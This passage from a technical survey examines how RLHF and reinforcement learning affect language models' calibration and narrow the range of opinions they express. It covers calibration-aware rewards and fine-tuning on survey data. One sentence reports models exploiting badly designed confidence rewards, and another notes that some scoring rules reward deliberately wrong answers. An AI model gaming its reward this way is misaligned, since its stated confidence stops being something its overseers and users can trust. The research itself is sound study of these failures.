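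It also fails when training changes the order of the model's confidences. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that, during training with GRPO, confidence became steadily worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even as accuracy improved. The formula for π\* doesn't predict this for two-answer questions, because it preserves the order of beliefs there. The decline could come from incomplete training, noise, or the way one network handles many kinds of question.

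Different questions may need different corrections. In the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on grade-school mathematics but overconfident on harder problems. Raising the temperature enough to fix the overconfidence would make the underconfidence worse. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) instead lets the temperature vary with the text, and finds this most useful for models after RLHF.

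### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

If cross-entropy rewards calibration, a little more cross-entropy training should improve calibration after preference training. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four aligned models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three datasets, with the correct letters as targets. For comparison, they fitted a single temperature to each model. The table shows ECE on new questions from the same datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions they left out of training.

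| Model | Same datasets: aligned | Temperature | Fine-tuned | ARC: aligned | Temperature | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Temperature scaling removed 42% to 60% of the calibration error on familiar datasets, but 12% to 74% on ARC. So most of these models had kept much of the order and spacing of their confidence levels, but a single temperature could not correct them on every dataset. Fine-tuning did better in six of the eight comparisons and raised accuracy on the familiar datasets by one to four percentage points. Adding an explicit penalty on calibration error helped little, so most of the improvement seems to have come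 from plain cross-entropy.

When Xiao and colleagues also trained the models to predict the text of the questions, accuracy on the familiar datasets rose much further, to 60–85%, but ECE there was 0.05 to 0.10, higher than with the simpler fine-tuning. An ECE penalty on its own drove a model towards random guessing, which is almost perfectly calibrated but right only a quarter of the time.

Xiao and colleagues blame the original overconfidence on preference collapse. They argue that a model that has learned to give nearly all the probability to the preferred response of a pair does the same with the letters A to D. This is plausible, but it assumes that overconfidence spreads from chat to exams. The formula alone doesn't imply that, because π\* is defined separately for each prompt and comparisons between chat responses rarely involve lettered options. The experiments started from finished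 models, so they show that the damage can be repaired but don't establish its cause.

### Results that don't fit one stage

By contrast, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning did most of the harm to calibration and that RLHF added almost nothing. The harm grew with longer fine-tuning and with unrepresentative synthetic data, and shrank when developers trained only a small set of added parameters. This looks like the overfitting that Dang and colleagues suspected, which cross-entropy does not prevent.

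In *SuperHF* (2023), RLHF slightly improved calibration when it started from the base model LLaMA (squared calibration error fell from 0.021 to 0.016) but worsened it when it started from an instruction-tuned model. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compared reasoning models with the models they came from on trivia questions. ECE was 0.042 higher after reinforcement learning alone and 0.015 to 0.073 higher after supervised fine-tuning alone, but a combination of the two improved calibration. These comparisons involve different models and data, so the improvement may not be due to the combination.

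Even a reward designed to do harm may have little effect on calibration in a short training run. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for sycophancy over two passes through the data, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose by only 0.006, which could easily be due to chance.

The mixed results count against a simple rule that reinforcement learning destroys calibration. They are compatible with the target formula, under which the change in calibration depends on β, how closely reward follows correctness, and whether the starting model was overconfident or underconfident. But because the formula allows so many outcomes, observing any one of them gives it little support.

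### Confidence in words

Several studies had found that token probabilities were poorly calibrated after RLHF. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) tested asking models to state their confidence instead. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, stated confidence was generally better calibrated than token probabilities, and combining it with temperature scaling often cut ECE by more than half.

The theory allows this. In the model whose probabilities went from 60/40 to 92/8, the probability of the top answer now overstates the model's confidence. But if the network still carries the information that the question is uncertain, it can write "60%" after the answer. Collapse does no harm to this stated number, because a model that writes "60%" every time is perfectly calibrated on questions where it is right 60% of the time.

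Stated confidence has a different weakness, because raters and reward models score some ways of expressing it higher than others. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored different wordings, and how often people relied on answers with each wording.

| Wording | Average reward | People relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
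| With an expression of certainty | 0.82 | 89% |
| With an expression of doubt | −1.86 | 10% |

The reward model gave plain assertions the highest scores and expressions of doubt the lowest. Even at β = 1, a reward gap of 5.9 multiplies the odds of a plain answer over a hedged one by about 360, compared with the reference model. Models were still more likely to express certainty than doubt at the maximum temperature, so recalibrating a model's probabilities doesn't correct how it expresses confidence in words.

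Developers can correct the reward model instead. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes two methods. The first adds explicit confidence scores to the comparisons, so that the reward model learns to reward high confidence in good answers and low confidence in bad ones. The second adjusts the reward during PPO according to the confidence stated in the answer. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, both methods gave lower ECE than ordinary PPO, with similar or better accuracy.

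Calibration varies widely among recent models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models for probabilities on a private set of multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, and its stated confidence clustered near 25% or above 80%. Two models beat the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models weren't always better. Modern post-training evidently doesn't always cause overconfidence, but the companies don't publish enough about their methods to show why the models differ.

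A harder test is to have a model predict its own success in research. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. After an audit removed 13, the model tried to resolve the rest. The AUROC was 0.714, which means that if we pick one conjecture it settled and one it didn't, the settled one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time. The order of its estimates was therefore informative, on problems whose answers it couldn't have memorised.

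### Changing the reward

If a reward for correctness alone causes overconfidence, a reward that also scores confidence should prevent it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the answer is correct with probability p, the average reward works out to

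p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward for any answer is therefore highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. When q equals p, the answer most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct receives an average reward of 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%.

Some scoring rules can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than one that is probably right. If the penalty were logarithmic instead of squared, the 60% answer would earn −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper scoring rules avoid this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found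 that models exploit badly designed confidence rewards on practical datasets.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so many questions could not be answered with certainty. The table also shows averages over six other datasets. All rows use stated confidence except the third, which uses the probabilities of the answer tokens from the model in the row above.

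| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other tasks: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to reason about its uncertainty. Adding that reasoning to the model trained for correctness lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while removing it from the RLCR model raised ECE only to 0.09. On mathematics, ECE was 0.26 with the ordinary reward and 0.10 with RLCR, with almost the same accuracy.

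The ordinary reward did not raise calibration error on every task. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because the base model's stated confidence was already far too high and training raised its accuracy. But an accuracy of 63% with an ECE of 0.37 means that the trained model claimed near-certainty almost every time, and an AUROC of 0.50 means that its stated confidence did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The damage is clearer on the other tasks, where accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose.

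This is the reverse of 2023. Here the token probabilities on HotpotQA were badly calibrated but still ranked answers well, whereas stated confidence had become useless. On mathematics, the token probabilities ranked answers little better than chance. Which kind of confidence remains useful after training depends on the model and the task, so a developer has to test each one.

RLCR corrects the model's stated confidence but not how often it gives each answer. If the model states its confidence honestly, the expected reward for an answer is p² instead of p. With two possible answers, the difference in reward is the same either way (0.36 − 0.16 = 0.60 − 0.40), so the target at β = 0.1 is still about 92/8, now with an accurate "60%" attached to the more likely answer. Damani and colleagues used no KL penalty, so their optimal policy would always give the more likely answer.

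A different reward can correct the probabilities themselves. *SanSi*, which trains a model to choose among fixed options, subtracts the model's probability for the chosen option from the usual reward of 1 or 0. Under a 92/8 policy, the favourite's average reward is 0.60 − 0.92, or −0.32, and the alternative's is +0.32, so training moves probability back to the alternative. At 60/40 both averages are zero, and training no longer shifts the probabilities on average. The average gradient is proportional to that of the Brier score. In three runs, this reward gave an ECE of 0.064 to 0.093, slightly better each time than supervised training on the correct answers. Reinforcement learning with the right reward can therefore match a method that is calibrated by design, so the usual overconfidence comes more from the reward than from policy gradients.

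Neither reward can teach a model to state confidence values it never produces, because, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, training on a model's own samples only scores the values it already produces. If a model states 90% or more on every question, training has no sample in which 40% earns a higher reward. The model trained with RLCR also still has substantial calibration error on unfamiliar tasks (an ECE of 0.21), and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be correct.

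## Narrowed opinions

When a model concentrates on its most likely answer, it can become more accurate on questions with a right answer, but on questions such as whether to raise a tax, some people's views stop appearing. Researchers have reported this since 2023, though discussions of it often combine three different claims: that a model's average opinion shifts, that one model's answers narrow, and that different models converge.

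### Shift, narrowing and convergence

Suppose 55% of a population support a new tax, 30% are undecided and 15% oppose it. The table compares this population with two invented models. In the average, support counts as 1, undecided as 0 and opposition as −1. The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by the population's.

| | Support | Undecided | Oppose | Average | Collision probability | Collision ratio |
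|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 55% | 30% | 15% | 0.40 | 0.415 | 1 |
| Narrowed model | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.88 | 0.817 | 1.97 |
| Reversed model | 15% | 30% | 55% | −0.40 | 0.415 | 1 |

The narrowed model's collision ratio is about 2, so it has half as many effective choices as the population (1.2 instead of 2.4). The reversed model has a perfect ratio but the wrong opinions, because collision probability doesn't depend on which answer is popular. Narrowing alone also shifts the average, here from 0.40 to 0.88, because it moves probability towards the majority. So a shifted average doesn't prove that the raters or developers disagree with the public.

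Convergence is a separate matter, since two models can each narrow to a different answer.

The theory predicts narrowing most directly, because a small KL coefficient amplifies majorities. Suppose raters choose between any two of these answers in proportion to their shares in the population, and the reference model gives all three the same probability. At β = 0.25, the target distribution is then 91% support, 8% undecided and 0.5% opposed, close to the narrowed model. The theory doesn't predict which way opinions will shift, because that depends on the raters and the reference model's existing probabilities. It also doesn't predict that different developers' models will converge unless the developers share data, raters or reward models.

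### The first survey studies

Opinion polls provide the human baseline that studies of creative writing usually lack. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They measured the probability each model gave to each answer letter, excluded refusals, and compared the resulting distributions with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. Because most answer options form a scale, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", their similarity score depends on how far probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the distributions are identical.

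All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was. The table shows some similarity scores for three OpenAI models: davinci, which had only been pre-trained; text-davinci-002, which learned from top-rated samples; and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with PPO.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
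| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

People often cite this study as evidence that human feedback moved models towards liberal and wealthy people, and in relative terms it did. Davinci matched liberals and the very conservative about equally well, while text-davinci-003 matched liberals better than the very conservative by 0.06. But text-davinci-003 matched liberals less well than davinci had. It typically gave more than 99% of the probability to one option, which no group of people does, and this lowered its similarity to every group. When Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's answers towards its most common view, text-davinci-003 resembled the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave more than 99% of the probability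 to approving of Joe Biden.

The similarity score also favours models that spread their answers across the options. If a group's answers on a four-point scale are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a model that always gives the group's most common answer scores 0.67, while one that picks each answer equally often scores 0.83. A base model can therefore look more representative than an aligned one even if its answers contain no more information about the group's opinions.

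The study is evidence against a general rule that models converge, because different human feedback seems to have made AI21's and OpenAI's models less alike. The two companies' base models matched the opinions of similar groups, especially moderates and people on lower incomes, perhaps because all had learned from similar web text. After training on human feedback, AI21's model still matched those groups, but OpenAI's moved towards liberal, educated and less religious people. These groups resemble the contractors OpenAI had described for InstructGPT, almost none of whom were 65 or older, and all the models matched older people poorly. OpenAI hasn't published who rated its commercial models, so the resemblance only suggests that the raters influenced the shift.

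In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to other countries. They put 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey to one of Anthropic's models, which was trained with RLHF and a set of written principles. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

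Changing the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on which countries' opinions the model's resembled. This counts against the idea that preference training always determines the direction in which opinions shift, although the result comes from only one model. The comparison doesn't test for narrowing, because the model's opinions could narrow while the ranking of countries by similarity stays the same.

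### Naming a group

Telling a model whose opinion to give can change its answers without restoring the range of views. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from a given country would answer, its answers became most similar to that country's. But on whether sex between unmarried adults is acceptable, the model replaced one narrow distribution with another. By default, it called this morally unacceptable 0.8% of the time. When asked to answer as a Russian, it called it unacceptable 73.9% of the time and acceptable 0.5% of the time. Among actual Russians, about 31% said unacceptable and 42% said acceptable. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make the model's answers most similar to those of the people who speak these languages.

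Santurkar and colleagues tried three ways of describing a group to the model and kept whichever worked best for each question. Most models then matched most groups slightly better, but the differences between groups remained. A model's leaning also varied by topic. On religion, the OpenAI models that were liberal overall matched conservatives best, so an instruction to correct an overall leaning could worsen the match on some topics.

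### Should a model mirror a population?

Both studies used multiple-choice questions, which people rarely ask a chatbot. Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained to avoid taking sides refused only 1% to 2% of these questions, and left open whether the same leanings would appear in conversation. Their results held when they reworded the prompts and reordered the options. But *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes earlier evidence that simulated survey answers vary with prompt design and change when a company updates its model.

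A deeper objection is that matching the public may be the wrong goal. Some common views are false or hateful, and Santurkar and colleagues offered their measure as a way to examine models, not as a score for developers to maximise. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three things that people might want instead of a single opinion:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers, usually within one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable.
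- A steerable model answers from a particular perspective when asked to.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some chosen population does.

These goals require different measurements. A model that always gives the same balanced summary of the arguments about a tax is Overton-pluralistic, but its collision probability is 1, so by the measures in most diversity studies it has collapsed completely. Preference training might even encourage such summaries if raters like them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument that this kind of pluralism is compatible with current methods, because longer answers usually include several views. The risk is false balance, in which a summary gives weak and strong positions equal space.

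Sampling answers from the population is a poor way to match an individual user's views. In the example population, a randomly chosen person agrees with a randomly drawn answer 41.5% of the time (the collision probability), but with the majority answer, supporting the tax, 55% of the time. A reward for agreeing with users would therefore favour always supporting the tax. A steerable model could do better than either strategy by adapting to each person, but it might tell people only what they already believe.

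Distributional pluralism is most useful for studying a population, for example by testing a questionnaire on simulated respondents. It requires choosing a population, and a general assistant has no obvious one. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues measured distributional pluralism by comparing models with their aligned versions on survey questions. After alignment, the Jensen–Shannon distance to Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. It hardly differed between the two GPT-3 versions (0.40 and 0.42), but the team couldn't confirm that these were a model and its aligned successor.

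### Simulated respondents

If alignment narrows opinions, it should hurt simulations of people most on questions that divide them. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SimBench* with 20 datasets of human choices and judgements, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic games. A model scores 100 if it matches the human distribution perfectly and 0 if it does no better than giving every answer equal probability. The best of the 45 models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

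They then compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On questions where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as people disagreed more (a correlation of −0.94) and became a loss when the entropy of the human answers exceeded about 80% of its maximum. A statistical decomposition attributed a gain of 6.46 points to tuning itself, probably through better instruction following, and a loss of 1.74 points to the lower entropy of the tuned models' answers, so tuning helped on balance.

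This pattern could arise without any special loss of minority views, because a tuned model that is more decisive on every question will do better where people mostly agree and worse where they are divided. Suppose a base model predicts a 60/40 split on every question and the tuned model predicts 85/15. If people split 90/10, the tuned model is off by 5 percentage points and the base model by 30. If people split 55/45, these errors are reversed.

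Hu and colleagues attribute the result to the mode-seeking KL divergence of RLHF, but their measurements don't test this explanation directly. They read token probabilities from base models but asked tuned models to write out a percentage for each option. The theory describes how often a policy gives each answer. A policy could write "55%, 30%, 15%" in every response, so narrow stated percentages reflect a faulty description of people rather than a lack of varied samples. The choice was reasonable for a benchmark, because the tuned models' written percentages matched people's answers much better than their token probabilities did. For the same reason, studies of token probabilities, including the early surveys, can understate how well an aligned model can describe disagreement.

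Narrow simulated answers can mislead a researcher about the average opinion as well as about minorities. A survey of 1,000 people from the example population would estimate the average as 0.40, with a margin of error of about 0.05. A thousand answers from the narrowed model would give 0.88 with a margin of 0.02, which is wrong but looks more precise. In *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models against seven real surveys on five types of statistical pattern. They found clear limits when the models received little information about each respondent. Skobelev and colleagues reported that the simulated people varied too little, and that fine-tuning one model on 1,000 real records made its data more realistic even for surveys outside the training set.

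More detail about a simulated person helps only if the model uses it well. In SimBench, the leading models did worse at simulating particular groups than the general population. The score fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice but only 1.2 for groups defined by gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most, so typical drops should be smaller. The title of a September 2026 study of the European Social Survey states a similar finding: *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*. "Silicon sampling" means using language models as survey respondents.

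Even a realistic spread of simulated answers may not be enough to predict the results of experiments. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three models simulate an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The resemblance between simulated and real answers was only weakly related to how well the simulations predicted the treatments' effects. Choosing models or prompts for realism could make those predictions worse. A simulation that overstates support by ten points both with and without a persuasive message still gets the message's effect right, while one that reproduces ordinary opinion perfectly but ignores the message misses that effect.

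### Fitting a model to many people's answers

Maximum likelihood training should restore a range of opinions if the training data contain it. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 90 tasks in which several outputs are valid, such as one person's survey answers, draws from a random distribution or poems in a given form. They fine-tuned base models on these tasks for one pass, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the outputs. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from human answers on two opinion datasets held out of training, where lower is better.

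| Dataset | Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global opinions | Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| | Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Political questions (Habermas) | Gemma 3 12B | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.149 |
| | Qwen3 14B | 0.127 | 0.434 | 0.123 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.155 | 0.242 | 0.151 |

Across seven datasets and three models, the developers' own instruction-tuned versions were further from the target than the base models in 20 of 21 comparisons. Spectrum Tuning improved on the base model in ten, matched it in ten and did worse in one. Instruction tuning had not destroyed the models' ability to represent disagreement. When applied to the instruction-tuned models, Spectrum Tuning lowered the average divergence from 0.228 to 0.069, the same level it reached from the base models.

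Another test gave each model some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and had it predict the rest. Gemma's accuracy was 42.1% before instruction tuning and 40.4% after it, but its average log loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means that the typical probability it gave to the person's real answer fell from 22% to less than 2%. The tuned model gave almost no probability to any option except its top choice. Spectrum Tuning brought the loss down to 1.36, but the resulting models are only about as capable as base models on standard tests, and so weaker than ordinary assistants.

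Skobelev and colleagues studied how much human data such a repair needs. They used two US surveys, the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES), as well as the World Values Survey (WVS). Each prompt contained a description of a demographic group, a question and the possible answers. They compared the model's collision probability with the share of pairs of respondents in the group who had given the same answer. They then fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on individual answers. The table shows the median collision ratio over thousands of combinations of question and group.

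| Model | GSS before | WVS before | ANES before | After, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.99–1.02 |

Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had between a third and two-thirds as many effective choices as people. After it, all four were almost exactly as varied as people. The typical gap within a single combination also shrank, from 0.07–0.63 to 0.02–0.03, so the medians were not hiding large errors in opposite directions. The improvement held when Skobelev and colleagues compared the models with respondents left out of training.

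The spread of answers can't be the only test. Qwen3.5 2B's collision ratio was nearly perfect before fine-tuning, but its answers varied in the wrong way, like the reversed model's. For the typical combination, every model in the study initially put at least 32% of its probability on the wrong options, and fine-tuning reduced this error to between 6% and 11% across the four models.

A small amount of data made that model worse, raising its GSS ratio to 2.22 early in fine-tuning before it returned to about 1. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all the models stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys, if training stopped at the best point. The GSS has 376 questions, so 3,000 examples provide only about eight answers per question, too few to show how opinion divides on each one. The models must have learned something that carries over between questions, perhaps simply to be less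 certain about opinions in general.

Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small transformers on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities to see where the errors come from. Models that started from random weights were too varied after training on the least data and too repetitive after training on more. Models that initially favoured common words were about 4.5 times as repetitive as the language after 500 training sequences, mainly because each had overfitted to chance patterns in its own sample. With still more data, both kinds approached the language's own level of repetition.

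In the code experiment described earlier, the two Qwen models wrote programs that varied too much, and the two Gemma models wrote programs that varied too little. To measure this variation, Skobelev and colleagues turned each program into a tree of its operations, ignoring comments and variable names, and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. The improvement after fine-tuning held when they compared only problems for which a model had produced usable programs both before and after it.

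### Why a close fit can't collapse

These results agree with the theorem that the gap in collision probability is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. The proof is short. Collision probability depends on two independent draws, so let p² stand for the distribution of a pair of draws from the target and π² for a pair from the model. The chance of any event, including a match, can't differ between two distributions by more than their total variation distance, TV. Pinsker's inequality limits TV to the square root of half the KL divergence, and the divergence for two independent draws is twice that for one:

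|C(p) − C(π)| ≤ TV(p², π²) ≤ √(½ KL(p²‖π²)) = √KL(p‖π)

The KL divergence between the example population and the narrowed model is 0.43, so the theorem limits the gap to 0.65. The actual gap is 0.40. If fine-tuning reduced the divergence to 0.01, the gap could be no larger than 0.1.

The theorem gives no reason to prefer the forward KL over the reverse. Total variation distance is symmetric, and Pinsker's inequality bounds it using either KL, so a close enough reverse-KL fit to the same population would also preserve its diversity.

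The guarantee is weak for long texts because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. A model whose divergence from its target is only 0.01 per token has a total divergence of 1 after 100 tokens, and the bound then allows a gap of any size. The theorem explains the survey results better than the code results and guarantees little about essays.

### Preference training after a good fit

A model fitted to a population may stop matching it after preference training. Skobelev and colleagues note that this training aims at a target policy, π\*, that may be less varied than the population, so even a model that reaches π\* exactly may lose diversity.

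Suppose fine-tuning has produced a model that supports the tax 55% of the time, is undecided 30% of the time and opposes it 15% of the time. Developers then use it as the reference model for RLHF, and raters from the same population again choose between answers in proportion to these shares. At β = 1, the target becomes 73% support, 22% undecided and 5% opposition. At β = 0.1, support rises to 99.9%. The population's majority counts twice, once in the reference model and again in the reward. If the raters instead judged only clarity and accuracy, and the three answers did equally well, the target would keep the original shares. The survey experiments show that narrowing isn't inherent in language models, but they stop before this stage and so don't show that restored diversity would survive preference training.

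The preference data can also lack the views that developers want to preserve. If they draw both responses in each pair from the narrowed model, only 4% of pairs contain one answer that opposes the tax and one that doesn't. In the other 96%, even a rater who strongly opposes the tax can't express that preference. More varied responses would solve this, but more raters wouldn't. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that standard ways of collecting comparisons cannot teach a model certain preferences, and introduces a dataset, Community Alignment, designed to record a wider range. The goal is for models to be able to represent people's preferences, not to adopt all of them, so that developers can then decide which ones a model should act on.
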